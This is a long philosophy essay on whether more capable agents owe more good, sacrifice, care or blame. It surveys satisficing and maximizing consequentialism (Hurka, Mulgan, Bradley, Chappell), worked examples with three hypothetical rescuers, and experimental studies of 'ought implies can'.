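# Should More Capable Agents Be Held to Higher Moral Standards?

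## What does it mean for a moral standard to depend on ability?

A moral standard depends on ability when what an agent must do to avoid acting wrongly changes with what that agent can do. Almost every standard depends on ability in a weak sense. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so a person who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. It is harder to say whether a surgeon, a billionaire or an unusually gifted organizer must do more good than other people simply because they can.

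Philosophers have argued about this mostly within consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which an act's rightness depends on how good its outcome is. Consequentialists agree that agents should promote the good but disagree about how much of it an agent has to produce. Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, sorts them into three groups. Maximizers hold that an act is wrong if any available alternative would have had a better outcome. Satisficers hold that an act is permissible if its outcome is good enough, even when the agent could have done better. Scalar consequentialists only rank acts as better or worse, without dividing them into right and wrong, so on their view there is no standard that could rise or fall.

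Maximizing ties the standard completely to ability, since each agent owes the most good it can do. This also makes the view hard to accept. Chappell's example is Peter Singer's argument that affluent people should keep giving to the poor until a further donation would hurt the giver more than it helped the recipient. Critics raise the demandingness objection, that morality cannot require so much. Chappell also takes a structural objection from Peter Railton, that it is odd to call an act wrong for falling just short of the best possible one when people reserve real criticism for conduct well below normal expectations. Maximizing also leaves no room for supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty, because duty already requires the best act.

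Turri lists several ways out. A consequentialist can, for example, give extra weight to bad consequences for the agent, or replace maximizing with satisficing. Economists had introduced satisficing in the 1950s as a shortcut that avoids searching for the best option. Michael Slote turned it into a claim about right and wrong in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984). In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) retells one of Slote's cases, in which someone has had a good lunch and would still enjoy a chocolate bar that is free and close by. It is hard to believe that this person does wrong by not getting it, or that a bystander does wrong by not fetching it for them.

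### Threshold, best attainable outcome and burden

A standard that requires agents to do enough good, rather than the most good, needs a threshold for what counts as enough. The best attainable outcome, M, is the most good an agent could do with its options. The threshold, T, is the least good the agent may do without acting wrongly. The required share is T divided by M. For a maximizer, T equals M, so the required share is 100% for every agent. For a satisficer, T is usually below M, and the share may differ from one agent to the next.

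Three hypothetical agents can each spend up to 2,000 hours a year, roughly a full-time job, saving lives. They differ only in how fast they work.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available per year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| People saved per hour | 0.005 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Time needed to save one person | 200 hours | 20 hours | 12 minutes |
| Best attainable outcome (M) | 10 people | 100 people | 10,000 people |

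The figures are invented, and the rates are constant to keep the arithmetic simple, though real effort tends to have diminishing returns. If T for Agent B were 25 people, B's required share would be 25%, and B would have to work 500 hours to reach it.

Those 500 hours are a burden on the agent. Weber (2025) notes in *When Enough Is Not Enough* that philosophers usually understand burdens as losses of welfare but sometimes as effort of will, and stays neutral between the two. A theory's demandingness is the weight of the burdens it imposes.

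Chappell argues in *Willpower Satisficing* that effort of will is the right measure of how demanding an act is. In Chappell's first example, a person who has never considered large donations could save many lives by giving away a certain portion of their savings. In the second, the same person wakes to find that they scheduled the transfer while sleepwalking, and that their dreams have half accustomed them to the idea. They only have to refrain from cancelling it, so the demand is easier even though they lose the same amount of money. Similarly, exercise benefits a lazy person on the whole but is still hard to begin. Someone who measures demands by lost welfare can answer that exercise is unpleasant at the time, which is itself a loss of welfare. Chappell replies that the lazy person may know they will feel better even during the exercise and still struggle to start. That seems right about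 exercise, but it does not show that welfare losses never count, and Chappell allows that much of the theory would survive if it counted both effort and welfare.

### Four meanings of a higher standard

Someone who wants the powerful to meet a higher standard may mean that they should do more good, sacrifice more, cause fewer harms and make fewer errors, or face harsher blame when they fail.

Requiring more good from an agent is easily confused with requiring more sacrifice. Suppose every agent had to give 200 hours a year, and in that time agent A would save one person, B would save ten and C would save a thousand. C would be required to do a thousand times as much good as A, but both would give up the same amount of time. A rule that required 1,000 hours from C and 200 from A would need a different defense, because it would take more of C's life.

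Weber argues that the goodness of an outcome is not always proportional to the burden of bringing it about, and so thinks no threshold based on good alone can answer the demandingness objection. A low threshold lets agents skip nearly effortless acts with splendid results, while a high one sometimes requires heavy sacrifices for results barely better than those of a much easier act. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell proposes limiting the burden instead. Agents can be required to exert effort only up to a ceiling, and within that ceiling they must do the most good they can. The amount of good required then rises with capability even if the ceiling stays the same, as in the 200-hour case.

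A demand for fewer harms and errors concerns how careful an agent must be. A highly skilled driver might owe strangers more careful driving than a novice does, without owing them a lift. *Personalizing Negligence Law* (Porat, 2016) describes a legal standard of care that is uniform across the population and rarely varies with the skills of the person acting. Courts ask what an ordinary, prudent member of the community would have done. Moral philosophers could still think that the law has practical reasons for uniformity that do not carry over to ethics.

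We can blame a more capable person more harshly without holding them to a stricter duty. If T were ten people for everyone, and A and C each saved only four, one might hold that both fell short by the same amount but that C deserved more blame. Criminal sentencing has a similar rule. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill* (2013), a judge raises the offense level by two if the defendant used a special skill in a way that significantly facilitated the crime or its concealment. The commentary in the Commission's *Role in the Offense* (2005) explains that people generally regard such offenders as more culpable. But the rule covers skill used to commit or conceal a crime, so it doesn't directly support blaming capable people more for failing to help.

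Chappell and Weber also use blame to define the threshold of moral obligation. On their account, acting wrongly means, roughly, acting in a way that makes blame fitting. They can therefore say that an agent always has most reason to do what is best, but does not always act wrongly by doing less. C's greater capability gives it a higher threshold than A if blame begins sooner for C, but not if blame begins at the same point for both and is only more severe for C.

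### Three ways of being more capable

An agent's capability is what it can bring about, given its means, skill, knowledge and stamina. Agent C is more capable than A and B in the simplest way, because it does more good per hour, and M reflects the whole difference.

An agent can also be more capable because it finds each hour of work easier. A twin of Agent B might save people at the same rate but find the work half as hard. Both have an M of 100, so a threshold that depended on M alone would be the same for both. A limit on burden would require more of the twin. If B had to work 200 hours and save ten people, the twin would have to work 400 hours and save 20. Chappell's account in *Willpower Satisficing* has this consequence, since the same act can take far more effort from one agent than from another. But a callous person may find the slightest kindness exhausting, and Chappell does not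 want callousness to reduce a person's obligations. The effort ceiling therefore has to be higher for people whose concern for others is inadequate, so not every difficulty an agent experiences can lower what it owes.

Better knowledge is a difficult case because it may not belong in M at all. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, gives the example of a chess game against Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. An ordinary player can make each move in a series that would beat Karpov, but still cannot beat him, because the player does not know which moves to make. Howard-Snyder argues that people likewise cannot produce the best consequences available to them, and since "ought" implies "can", it is false that they ought to. A defender of objective consequentialism can reply that the theory only tells an agent to perform particular acts, each of which the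 agent can perform.

Either way, we have to decide what M covers in the chess case. If it covers every series of acts that an agent could physically carry out, the novice's best attainable result against Karpov is a win, the same as a grandmaster's, and expertise adds nothing to capability. It makes more sense to count only what an agent can reach through choices it is in a position to identify. On this definition, a doctor and a passer-by with the same patient and the same medicines have different Ms. Knowledge also bears on error and blame, since a doctor can foresee mistakes that a passer-by cannot.

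### What sets the threshold?

Ben Bradley argues in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006) that a simple threshold can permit an agent to prevent good. Later satisficers have worked harder to meet this objection than any other. Suppose 50 people will survive if Agent B does nothing, and the threshold T is 25. B could interfere so that only 25 survive, and the outcome would still count as good enough. Turri answers that an outcome that is worse for no reason is not good enough in its context, and Chappell builds the same idea into the effort ceiling.

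That answer relies heavily on context. Bradley recognized that a threshold might vary with the situation, but he pointed out that someone would then have to say which features of the situation set it, and he declined to try. His demand is fair but hard to meet. Slater (2023), in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, finds that for traditional versions of satisficing, every account of "good enough" seems either so strict that it defeats the purpose of the theory or so lax that it permits terrible acts.

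The agent's capability is one candidate for the missing feature. As early as 1984, Slote suggested that "enough" might be a function of the best results the agent can attain. In the notation used here, T would be a function of M, but his suggestion does not specify which function. T might be a constant fraction of M, a fraction that shrinks as M grows, or something else. M reflects circumstances as well as talent, since even a brilliant doctor has a low M in a village where nobody is ill. This problem does not arise for the three agents because they face the same opportunities.

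There is some reason to think that capability is not an arbitrary choice. In *Deontic Pluralism*, Chappell describes two principled ways to locate the line. The first is to find the point at which an agent's other reasons, such as the sacrifice involved, become strong enough to justify refusing to do more. An hour of C's time saves a thousand times as many people as an hour of A's, so C has much stronger moral reasons to do more, and the same sacrifice should justify refusal less easily. The second is to ask how much effort an adequately concerned person would be willing to make. Even if that were the same for A and C, C's effort would produce far more good. Either way, T would rise with capability, though by different amounts.

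The rival view sets a fixed threshold, one amount of good that counts as enough for every agent. Hurka calls this absolute-level satisficing and contrasts it with comparative satisficing, on which an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. If things are fairly bad and the agent could at best raise them somewhat above the absolute level, neither view requires the best outcome. If things are so bad that no available act would reach that level, the absolute view requires the agent to do as much good as possible, as maximizing would, while the comparative view requires only a reasonable percentage of the possible improvement. If things are already above the level, the absolute view requires nothing further, but the comparative view still requires that percentage.

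Hurka criticizes both. Comparative satisficing would allow someone who could relieve all of another person's intense pain, without giving anything up, to relieve only a reasonable part of it. A fixed threshold for achievement would let a Bach or an Einstein stop after very little effort.

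## Why does a fixed threshold ask so little of a very capable agent?

Hurka's complaint about Bach and Einstein concerns talent, but a fixed threshold has the same effect on any agent who can do far more good than others. In Bradley's precise formulation, an act is right if and only if it has a utility of at least some fixed number n or it maximizes utility. The threshold T is therefore the smaller of n and M, where M is the maximum utility available to the agent.

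As Weber notes, the part about maximizing covers cases in which no available outcome is good enough. Without it, an agent too weak to reach n would act wrongly whatever it did.

Suppose that utility is the number of people saved, that a year's work counts as one act, and that the threshold n is 20. Agent A can save only 10 people in a year, so it must work all 2,000 of its hours and still falls 10 short. Agent B reaches 20 after 400 hours, and Agent C after 4. Agent C may then spend its remaining 1,996 hours as it likes, although it could save another 9,980 people in that time.

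The required share is 100% for A, 20% for B and 0.2% for C. For any agent who can reach n, the share is n divided by M, so it halves each time M doubles. An agent who could save 500 people an hour would meet the threshold in less than three minutes a year.

The rule is also hardest on the weakest agent. Consequentialists adopted satisficing so that morality would leave people some time for their own lives, but A spends the year exactly as A would under maximizing, while C has almost the whole year free.

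Choosing a different n changes the hours without removing the problem.

| Value of n | Hours A must work | Hours B must work | Hours C must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 200 | 2 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 400 | 4 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

When n is low enough for all three agents to reach it, the hours each must work are inversely proportional to its speed, so A must work a thousand times as long as C. Setting n at 100 takes up all of A's and B's working hours, while C finishes in half a working week. C would have to work 200 hours only if we set n at 1,000, which A would need a century to reach. Counting by the day or by the lifetime would change the numbers in the table but not this pattern.

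A defender of the rule could say that equal results are a good kind of equality. In four hours C has saved twice as many people as A can save in a year, and it seems odd to tell C that this is not enough. *The Demands of Consequentialism* (Mulgan 1994) describes a case that counts against this defense. Two doctors, Speedy and Steady, start work at the same moment in an overstretched emergency ward. Steady tires easily, and after one unit of time she is exhausted and rests, leaving many patients untreated. Speedy is extremely fit. After two units of time she has treated twice as many patients as Steady and still feels fresh, but she rests while a few patients are waiting. Mulgan thinks that Steady may rest and Speedy may not, and most readers will probably agree. But Speedy has treated more patients, so any fixed threshold that allows Steady to rest also allows Speedy to rest.

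By Mulgan's figures, the two doctors work at the same average rate, so Speedy's advantage is stamina rather than speed. The verdict against Speedy still applies to C, because her fault is stopping while she is fresh, and C stops after four hours in a year.

Mulgan argues that when we say someone has done enough for one day, we usually mean their effort, not their results. He adds that effort cannot be the only thing that matters, since a sacrifice we would require to save a life might be too much to ask to spare somebody an inconvenience. Jamieson and Elliot (2009), in *Progressive Consequentialism*, give an example that fits this view, although they use it to show why satisficing is attractive. Someone spends six nights a week building houses for a charity and the seventh watching television, and few of us would criticize them for the seventh. We don't need to know how many houses they built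 to reach that judgment. If a much faster builder put up the same number in one night and took the other six off, we would be less sure that they had done enough.

Everyday thinking about charity often allows for ability in another way, by measuring donations in percentages rather than sums of money. To illustrate an act that is better than duty requires, Turri's *Satisficing* compares donating five percent with donating fifty percent. Five percent is more money for a rich donor than for a poor one, so anyone who thinks in percentages has already given up a fixed threshold.

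### Bach, Einstein and the duty to develop talent

Hurka's Bach and Einstein case assumes an objective, or perfectionist, view of what is good. Subjective views equate a person's good with a state such as pleasure, happiness or the satisfaction of desire. Objective views equate it with things like knowledge, achievement and virtue, regardless of how much the person wants or enjoys them. If achievement is good in itself, people have a duty to develop their talents whether or not this benefits others.

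Someone as talented as Bach or Einstein can pass the threshold for achievement, both in his own field and generally, with little effort. Hurka finds it unacceptable that the duty to develop one's talents should end there, because it seems to apply to the most gifted people at least as much as to the least gifted.

Raising the threshold until it required serious work from a Bach would turn the theory into a maximizing one for nearly everyone. Hurka notes in a parenthesis that a threshold that high would never come into play for most people. Those who cannot reach it must achieve as much as they can. The same is true of the three agents, since any n large enough to keep C busy leaves A and B with no free time.

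Our reaction to an idle Bach may come from what other people lose. He deprives listeners of beautiful music, just as an idle Einstein deprives everybody of a deeper understanding of the universe. Hurka accepts that these reasons exist but thinks we can separate them from the self-regarding ones, which he says do not then look weakest in the most talented people. This is the easiest step to doubt, because it is hard to picture Bach's idleness without thinking of the missing music. If we imagine him alone on an island with a harpsichord, some of us will find that the sense of a duty fades. But even if our reaction comes from what listeners lose, it is still a reaction against letting a highly capable agent stop early, so the doubt does little to help the fixed threshold.

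Hurka also suggests, more tentatively, that more talented people have, if anything, a stronger duty to develop their talents, and so do a greater wrong by neglecting them. He sees something like this in Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century philosopher who wanted society to maximize the excellence of its few most excellent members.

However, a stronger duty need not mean a higher threshold. Hurka concludes that people should develop their talents as far as possible, so the required share is 100% for both Bach and a mediocre organist. Bach must achieve more because his M is higher, and on the tentative suggestion he also does worse if he fails. A philosopher who wants a threshold that rises with talent but stays below M can therefore use Hurka's objection to the fixed threshold, but still needs a separate argument against maximizing. In a note, Hurka grants that comparative satisficing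 is less counterintuitive here than the fixed kind, because it leaves Bach and Einstein with some duty to develop their gifts, though he still prefers maximizing.

### Why a fixed threshold suits happiness

Hurka thinks happiness is different, and his explanation is the best defense of a fixed threshold. A bystander who need not fetch a chocolate bar for someone who feels fine would have to help if that person were miserable. We must do what we can to make people reasonably happy, but we need not make them ecstatic. Hurka finds the same contrast in ordinary language. A person can be simply happy or content, while words like "excellence" and "perfection" suggest that we should go as far as possible. This is thin evidence, and Hurka admits that the contrast is imperfect among philosophers, since many utilitarians have wanted the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He claims only that,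 on balance, our intuitions favor a fixed threshold for subjective values and maximizing for perfectionist ones.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called happiness "satiable", meaning that a person can satisfy its demands completely. He thought a happy person could not become happier, just as a perfectly round circle could not become rounder. Hurka disagrees, because a happy person would be happier still if they felt more intensely satisfied with their life as a whole. He thinks happiness is satiable only in a normative sense, because there is no moral demand to make a happy person happier, even though they could be.

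If that is right, we have a reason to put the threshold in one particular place, which we lack for most fixed thresholds. Jamieson and Elliot object that satisficers have no principled way to say what is good enough. They ask why 20% of the best outcome is a better choice than 19.9% or 20.1%, and we could also ask why n should be 20 people rather than 19 or 21. They also doubt that any threshold could be good enough regardless of the features of the agent and the world. But if happiness stops generating demands at a certain point, the threshold belongs at that point.

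Nielsen (2019), in *Sufficiency and Satiable Values*, takes a similar approach to distributive justice. Sufficientarians hold that the important thing is for people to have enough, and Nielsen defines enough as the complete fulfillment of the values that matter to justice. Critics usually object that any threshold is arbitrary and that sufficientarianism gives no weight to what happens above it. Nielsen argues that neither objection applies to a threshold of this kind. The argument works only for values that people can fulfill completely. Hurka's "reasonably happy" has no such sharp boundary, so he can explain why there is a threshold but not exactly where it falls.

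### Enough in the world, or enough from the agent?

Hurka's defense concerns how well off people are, whereas the rule that let C stop after four hours concerned how much C had done. Mulgan argues that Slote confuses the two, and distinguishes three things that someone might call good enough: the outcome, which is the situation after the agent has acted; the agent's contribution, which is the difference the agent made; and the agent's effort or sacrifice. A contented person does not need a chocolate bar, no matter how few the bystander has handed out that day. But if people are still dying, the situation is not satisfactory, even if C has already saved 20 of them.

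Mulgan tests the idea of a good enough contribution with a story about an agent of almost unlimited capability. Achilles is locked in a room with a keypad and a screen that shows how many people live below the poverty line. If he types a number, that many people will rise out of poverty, he will lose nothing, and the door will open. Every number takes the same negligible effort to enter. Achilles types a large number, but one far below the number on the screen, and explains that it was good enough.

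If the threshold were the good done by lifting a million people out of poverty, Achilles could type one million and leave everyone else poor. Mulgan finds this absurd and considers how Achilles might defend it. Achilles could truthfully say that he and his family do not need anyone else to escape poverty, but that is no reason to refuse help he could give without any sacrifice. He would have a much better reason if no one needed more, but the people he left behind do. He cannot appeal to Hurka's remarks about happiness either, because they only justify not improving lives that are already going reasonably well.

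A satisficer could respond by attaching the threshold to the people affected rather than to the agent. An act would then be good enough if it left everyone with at least a certain level of welfare. Hurka states the fixed-threshold view in this form, saying that if the good is pleasure, agents must ensure that everyone is above some level of it. This version gives the right answer for Achilles, who would have to type the full number on the screen and could then leave.

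A fixed threshold leaves anyone weaker than Achilles much less free to pursue their own projects. Bradley argues that a high threshold of welfare for everyone amounts in practice to maximizing, and credits the point to Mulgan. Mulgan starts from one of Slote's cases of costless benevolence, in which a dead warrior asks the gods to make his family fairly well-off. The warrior may have done enough for his family, but he has done nothing for anyone else. To do enough for each person, he would have to make everyone who will ever live fairly well-off before turning to his own projects. People in the actual world who followed this maxim would never get to their own projects, because there would always be someone they could help who was not yet fairly well-off.

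In Bradley's formula, no act open to an ordinary person would reach n, so the maximizing clause would always apply. A, B and C would each have to work all 2,000 hours. C's required share would rise from 0.2% to 100%, and A would be no better off than before. Lowering the level of welfare would not release them as long as more people were below it than they could lift. But if the world were so rich and safe that hardly anyone fell below the level, the same threshold would require little of anybody, which seems right. Hurka can accept all this, since he is asking which principle suits which kind of value. It is a much bigger problem for someone who adopted satisficing to make morality less demanding.

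Going back to contributions is also difficult, because we can only measure what an agent has contributed by comparing the actual outcome with some alternative. Jamieson and Elliot face this problem with their theory, progressive consequentialism, which requires agents to improve the world. They first compare the outcome with the world as it was before the act. By that measure, an agent need do nothing when things are improving anyway, but must make an enormous effort when things are getting worse. They next compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This gives moral weight to the difference between acting and failing to act, which consequentialists generally think doesn't matter in itself.

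An agent's contribution could also be measured against what the agent would have done out of its own inclinations. Jamieson and Elliot object that this would make morality extremely demanding for Gandhi, whose good works are already part of the baseline, and extremely undemanding for the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff, who could act rightly by showing a little common decency. Requiring each agent to save 20 people more than its baseline would have the same fault. If Agent B would save 60 people a year out of kindness, B would have to save 80, while an equally fast but indifferent colleague would have to save 20. Jamieson and Elliot settle on a different baseline, a world in which the agent does not exist. B and the colleague then both have to save 20, and C again owes four hours of work.

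Weber rejects thresholds of good as an answer to the demandingness objection, but suggests that a theory of justice might still use them to specify what each individual has a basic moral claim to. This would preserve much of what is attractive in Hurka's view of happiness. However, a claim to a reasonably good life is not a claim against anyone in particular, so we would still have to decide how much of the work of meeting it falls to A, B and C.

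## Does greater power bring greater obligation?

One familiar answer is that whoever can do most of the work has a duty to do most of it. The idea is very old. In Luke 12:48, at the end of a parable about servants and their master, Jesus says that much will be demanded of people who have received much. In May 1793 the Committee of Public Safety, an executive body of revolutionary France, told the representatives of the National Convention that great responsibility follows inseparably from great power. Winston Churchill, then a junior minister at the Colonial Office, went further in a 1906 debate about the native people of South Africa. He told Parliament that Britain's responsibility was "directly proportionate" to its power, and that there could be no responsibility without power.

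The best-known statement of the idea that great responsibility must come with great power is a caption in the last panel of the first Spider-Man story, from 1962. Peter Parker, a teenager who gained superhuman strength from a radioactive spider's bite, had let a burglar run past him, and the same burglar later killed Peter's Uncle Ben.

Only Churchill's version gives a rate at which responsibility should grow, and its effect depends on whether we measure responsibility in lives saved or in time. C saves people a thousand times as fast as A. If we measure lives saved, C must save a thousand times as many people as A, which takes both agents equally long. If we measure time, C must work a thousand hours for every hour A works. Since C has only 2,000 hours a year, A would then owe at most two hours a year.

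The maxim also leaves open what kind of duty the powerful have. Okapal (2022) points out in *She-Hulk* that most versions are compatible with a minimal code that requires people only to do no harm. The heroine of the television series he discusses, a lawyer who gains superhuman strength, asks whether people with power must only avoid misusing it or must also protect people without it.

### Ability as the removal of an excuse

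Churchill's remark that there is no responsibility without power is a form of "ought implies can", the principle that people have no duty to do what they cannot do. However, being able to do something does not create a duty to do it. Mumford and Anjum observe in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* that people can talk all day but have no duty to, and that they can strangle a stranger but have a duty not to.

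In *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, Buckwalter quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's claim that people and organizations "can have obligations if but only if they have adequate capabilities" for meeting them. The word "can" implies that capability makes an obligation possible but is not enough to create one.

The principle implies only that the threshold T never exceeds M. Agent A cannot have a duty to save 11 people in a year, because it can save only ten, while C could have a duty to save as many as 10,000. But a fixed threshold of ten for all three agents would also satisfy the principle, and so would a threshold of zero. "Ought implies can" therefore takes away an excuse that weaker agents have, but it does not support a higher standard in any of the four senses.

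Several teams have tested whether ordinary people accept even this much. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight online experiments with about 40 people in each condition. In the seventh, 160 Americans read about Michael, who is alone in a park when a small girl falls into a pond. In one version he can swim fast enough to save her, and in the other he can't because his legs are suddenly paralyzed. Some participants answered a question about his moral obligation and others about his legal obligation.

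When Michael could have saved the girl, 83% of those who judged his moral obligation said that he was obligated and able to save her. When he was paralyzed, 78% said that he was obligated but unable. His ability made much more difference to blame. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same groups rated his blame at an average of 4.05 when he could have saved her and 2.03 when he could not. Buckwalter and Turri concluded that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept that blame implies ability.

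In *Does ought imply can?*, Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) replied that participants had simply picked the best summary of the story. In one of the original stories, Walter promises to collect a friend from the airport and then has a serious car accident. The story contains an obligation and then an inability, so "obligated, but not able" describes it well, even for a reader who thinks the accident canceled the obligation.

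When Kurthy and colleagues repeated the original question, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When they changed the wording to "obligated, even if not able" and offered "not obligated, because not able" as an alternative, only 5% said that Walter was obligated. In another study, they asked 31 people who had chosen "obligated, but not able" whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident. Twenty-three said no.

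They then retested four of the original stories with clearer questions. The table shows how many participants said that someone physically unable to act was still obligated to act.

| Story | Buckwalter and Turri | Kurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walter cannot keep a promise to collect a friend | 80% | 1% |
| A paralyzed playground worker cannot remove broken glass | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% |
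| A lifeguard can reach only one of two swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| A suddenly paralyzed bystander cannot save a drowning girl | 88% | 27% |

Buckwalter has a good answer to part of this criticism. Participants also attributed a duty to a man who had been unable to use his legs since birth, and they cannot have meant that his duty ended when he lost the ability, because he never had it. Kurthy and colleagues retested the case of sudden paralysis but not the lifelong one. Still, their evidence is better on the main point, because they asked directly whether the obligation still held. They also checked whether the words "because" and "even if" had influenced people's answers. In the playground story, 88% denied the obligation with those words and 84% without them.

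Fault complicates the link between ability and obligation. *Blame, Not Ability, Impacts Moral "Ought" Judgments for Impossible Actions* (Chituc, Henne and colleagues, 2016) asked about Adams, who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way, and in the other he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45.

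*An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) reports how participants judged Adams, who had promised to meet a friend at noon but could no longer get there in time. When he was stranded, 68% denied that he still ought to meet his friend, but when he had stayed at home on purpose, 60% said that he ought to. In a further experiment, judgments of "ought" correlated with judgments of blame but not significantly with judgments of ability. Kurthy and colleagues suspect that some people misread the story, since it is strange to promise a friend something and then deliberately make the promise impossible to keep.

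People may also use the word "ought" for more than one purpose. *How "ought" exceeds but implies "can"* (2017) presents a theory that "ought" claims both describe responsibilities and encourage people to fulfill them. Someone who says that Adams ought to be at lunch may be expressing disapproval of how he behaved, or urging him to do what he can, without believing that he has a duty to arrive on time.

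All these experiments vary only whether a person can act. None compares someone who could save one swimmer with someone who could save ten, so they test whether T can exceed M, not whether T rises with M. Even if Buckwalter and Turri were right, their finding would not support the maxim. Their participants attributed the obligation to Michael about equally often whether or not he could swim, so his power cannot have been their reason for attributing it.

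### Preventing harm at a small cost

Peter Singer's argument about poverty implies that more capable people are obliged to do more, without relying on a special principle about power. As restated on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, the argument is that absolute poverty is bad, that we could prevent some of it without a comparable sacrifice, and that we should prevent bad things whenever we can do so without such a sacrifice. Singer's example is a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by could save but would get their clothes wet. In 1972 he also proposed a weaker version, which requires people to help only if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant.

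The same moral rule applies to everyone, but it can require more of agents with more options. In a discussion of utilitarianism, *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Robichaud, 2005) describes Clark Kent, the newspaper reporter who is secretly Superman, choosing between attending a press conference and rescuing a plane with a failing engine. A utilitarian would tell him to rescue the plane, even though he will lose his job for missing the conference. Under the same principle, an ordinary reporter, who cannot catch a falling plane, may attend the conference.

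A more capable agent may also need less time for each rescue. Saving one person takes A 200 hours, B 20 hours and C 12 minutes. Suppose agents must save others when the sacrifice is small, meaning no more than eight hours of work. If that limit applies to each rescue separately, A and B need not save anyone, while C must keep saving people until it has used up its 2,000 hours. If the limit applies to the whole year, C must save 40 people and may then stop.

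Singer's principle therefore supports requiring capable agents to do more good, however we count the sacrifice. It supports requiring C to sacrifice more only if we count the sacrifice separately for each rescue. It also gives a reason to blame C more harshly, because saving 12 minutes is a much worse excuse for letting someone die than saving 200 hours.

Most people seem to care how much helping demands of the helper. According to *Anticipated Guilt for Not Helping and Anticipated Warm Glow for Helping*, they see a high responsibility to help when helping takes no effort and a low one when it takes a lot. Similarly, *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* (Trautmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the generosity people consider right rises steeply with income.

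PsyPost's *Study finds high-status individuals are held to stricter ethical standards* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers told 2,243 Americans the annual incomes of two people, one of whom could transfer any amount from $0 to $100 to the other. Participants said how much would be appropriate. They expected people with higher incomes to give more, whatever the recipient earned.

Outside the laboratory, a rich person can usually do more good than a poor person and would miss each dollar less. In this experiment nobody could give away more than $100, so rich and poor givers could do the same amount of good for the same recipient. The obvious remaining difference is that the rich giver would miss the money less. Participants may also have wanted to narrow the gap between rich and poor. Neither explanation requires believing that capability by itself creates duties.

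However, people disagree about what counts as a small cost, and their answers vary with their own income. *Passing the buck to the wealthier* (Berman, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2020) asked 505 people to imagine a household income of $50,000 and say how much it would be morally appropriate to donate. Their answers were roughly 17% lower for each additional $10,000 of their actual income. In a second study, of 1,002 people, participants' own income also predicted how much they thought a similar person earning $50,000 ought to give.

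A likely reason is that we overestimate how much money richer people have to spare. Berman and colleagues asked participants how easily they could make a one-time $2,000 payment if they earned $50,000, and lower earners expected to find it easier than higher earners did. When the researchers pooled 15 of their studies, with 7,163 participants, they found that people overestimated how much spare money higher earners had but were more accurate about lower earners. People at every income level therefore tend to think that someone richer should do the giving.

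The rich may still be wrong about how much they can spare. Berman and colleagues suggest that people who earn more get used to their comforts and start to see them as necessities. They cite a survey in which only 31% of American millionaires considered themselves wealthy. Poorer people, meanwhile, may not foresee the expenses that come with a higher income. Such mistakes would be a problem for any rule that depends on the size of a burden. If each agent judges its own burden, the most capable may conclude that they can spare very little.

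### Vulnerability and the reach of action

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we have special responsibilities toward people who are especially vulnerable to our actions and choices, and that these responsibilities grow stronger the more we can affect their interests. A parent owes an infant a great deal because the infant's life depends on what the parent does, whether or not the parent promised anything.

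On this view, power is a relation between particular parties, so an agent's total capability does not determine what it owes. If C is the only rescuer who can reach a flooded village, the villagers are much more vulnerable to C than they would be if fifty other rescuers were coming. A frail grandparent alone with a baby has a heavy responsibility but very little power over anything else.

Goodin's argument supports requiring agents on whom others depend to do more good and take more care to avoid harm. Highly capable agents often have many people depending on them. But a starving stranger is vulnerable to the choices of anyone with money to spare, so if we extend the argument to everyone an agent could help, it comes close to Singer's principle.

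In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that our responsibility has to extend as far as our power does. In his view, earlier moral thinkers could concentrate on people nearby and on the near future because humans could do little to affect anyone else. Modern technology, however, can damage the conditions of life for people who will be born centuries from now. Jonas concluded that we must not endanger the future of genuinely human life.

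This argument mainly supports causing less harm and making fewer errors. It does not show that capable individuals must do more good, partly because Jonas was concerned above all with what humanity can do collectively. An ordinary driver contributes to climate change without being powerful in the way C is.

### Responsibility for what an agent fails to do

Peter Parker did not kill his uncle, so he can be responsible for the death only if people can be responsible for omissions. Mumford and Anjum think people can be, although they deny that omissions are causes. On their theory, causes are real powers at work, and a missing action has no powers. So the burglar's bullet caused the death, and Peter's failure to stop the burglar allowed it.

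In one example, philosophers and theologians play tug-of-war. The teams are equally strong, so the rope stays still until one philosopher gives up and walks away. The theologians then win, and their pulling causes the victory, since the philosopher who left is no longer exerting any force. His teammates may still hold him responsible, because he had the power to keep pulling.

We don't need to be sure that the agent would have succeeded. The even stronger Hulk, for example, might have held Spider-Man back. Mumford and Anjum think it is enough that Spider-Man would have made the burglar's capture much more likely by trying.

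The two philosophers also think responsibility comes in degrees. If a man is drowning in a lake, the strongest swimmer present has more responsibility to jump in than the weaker ones. If a rich man and a poor man both knowingly do nothing about a famine, both are to blame, but the rich man more so. This view directly supports blaming more capable agents more harshly. It also bears on the capacity principle, which concerns who should act when several people could.

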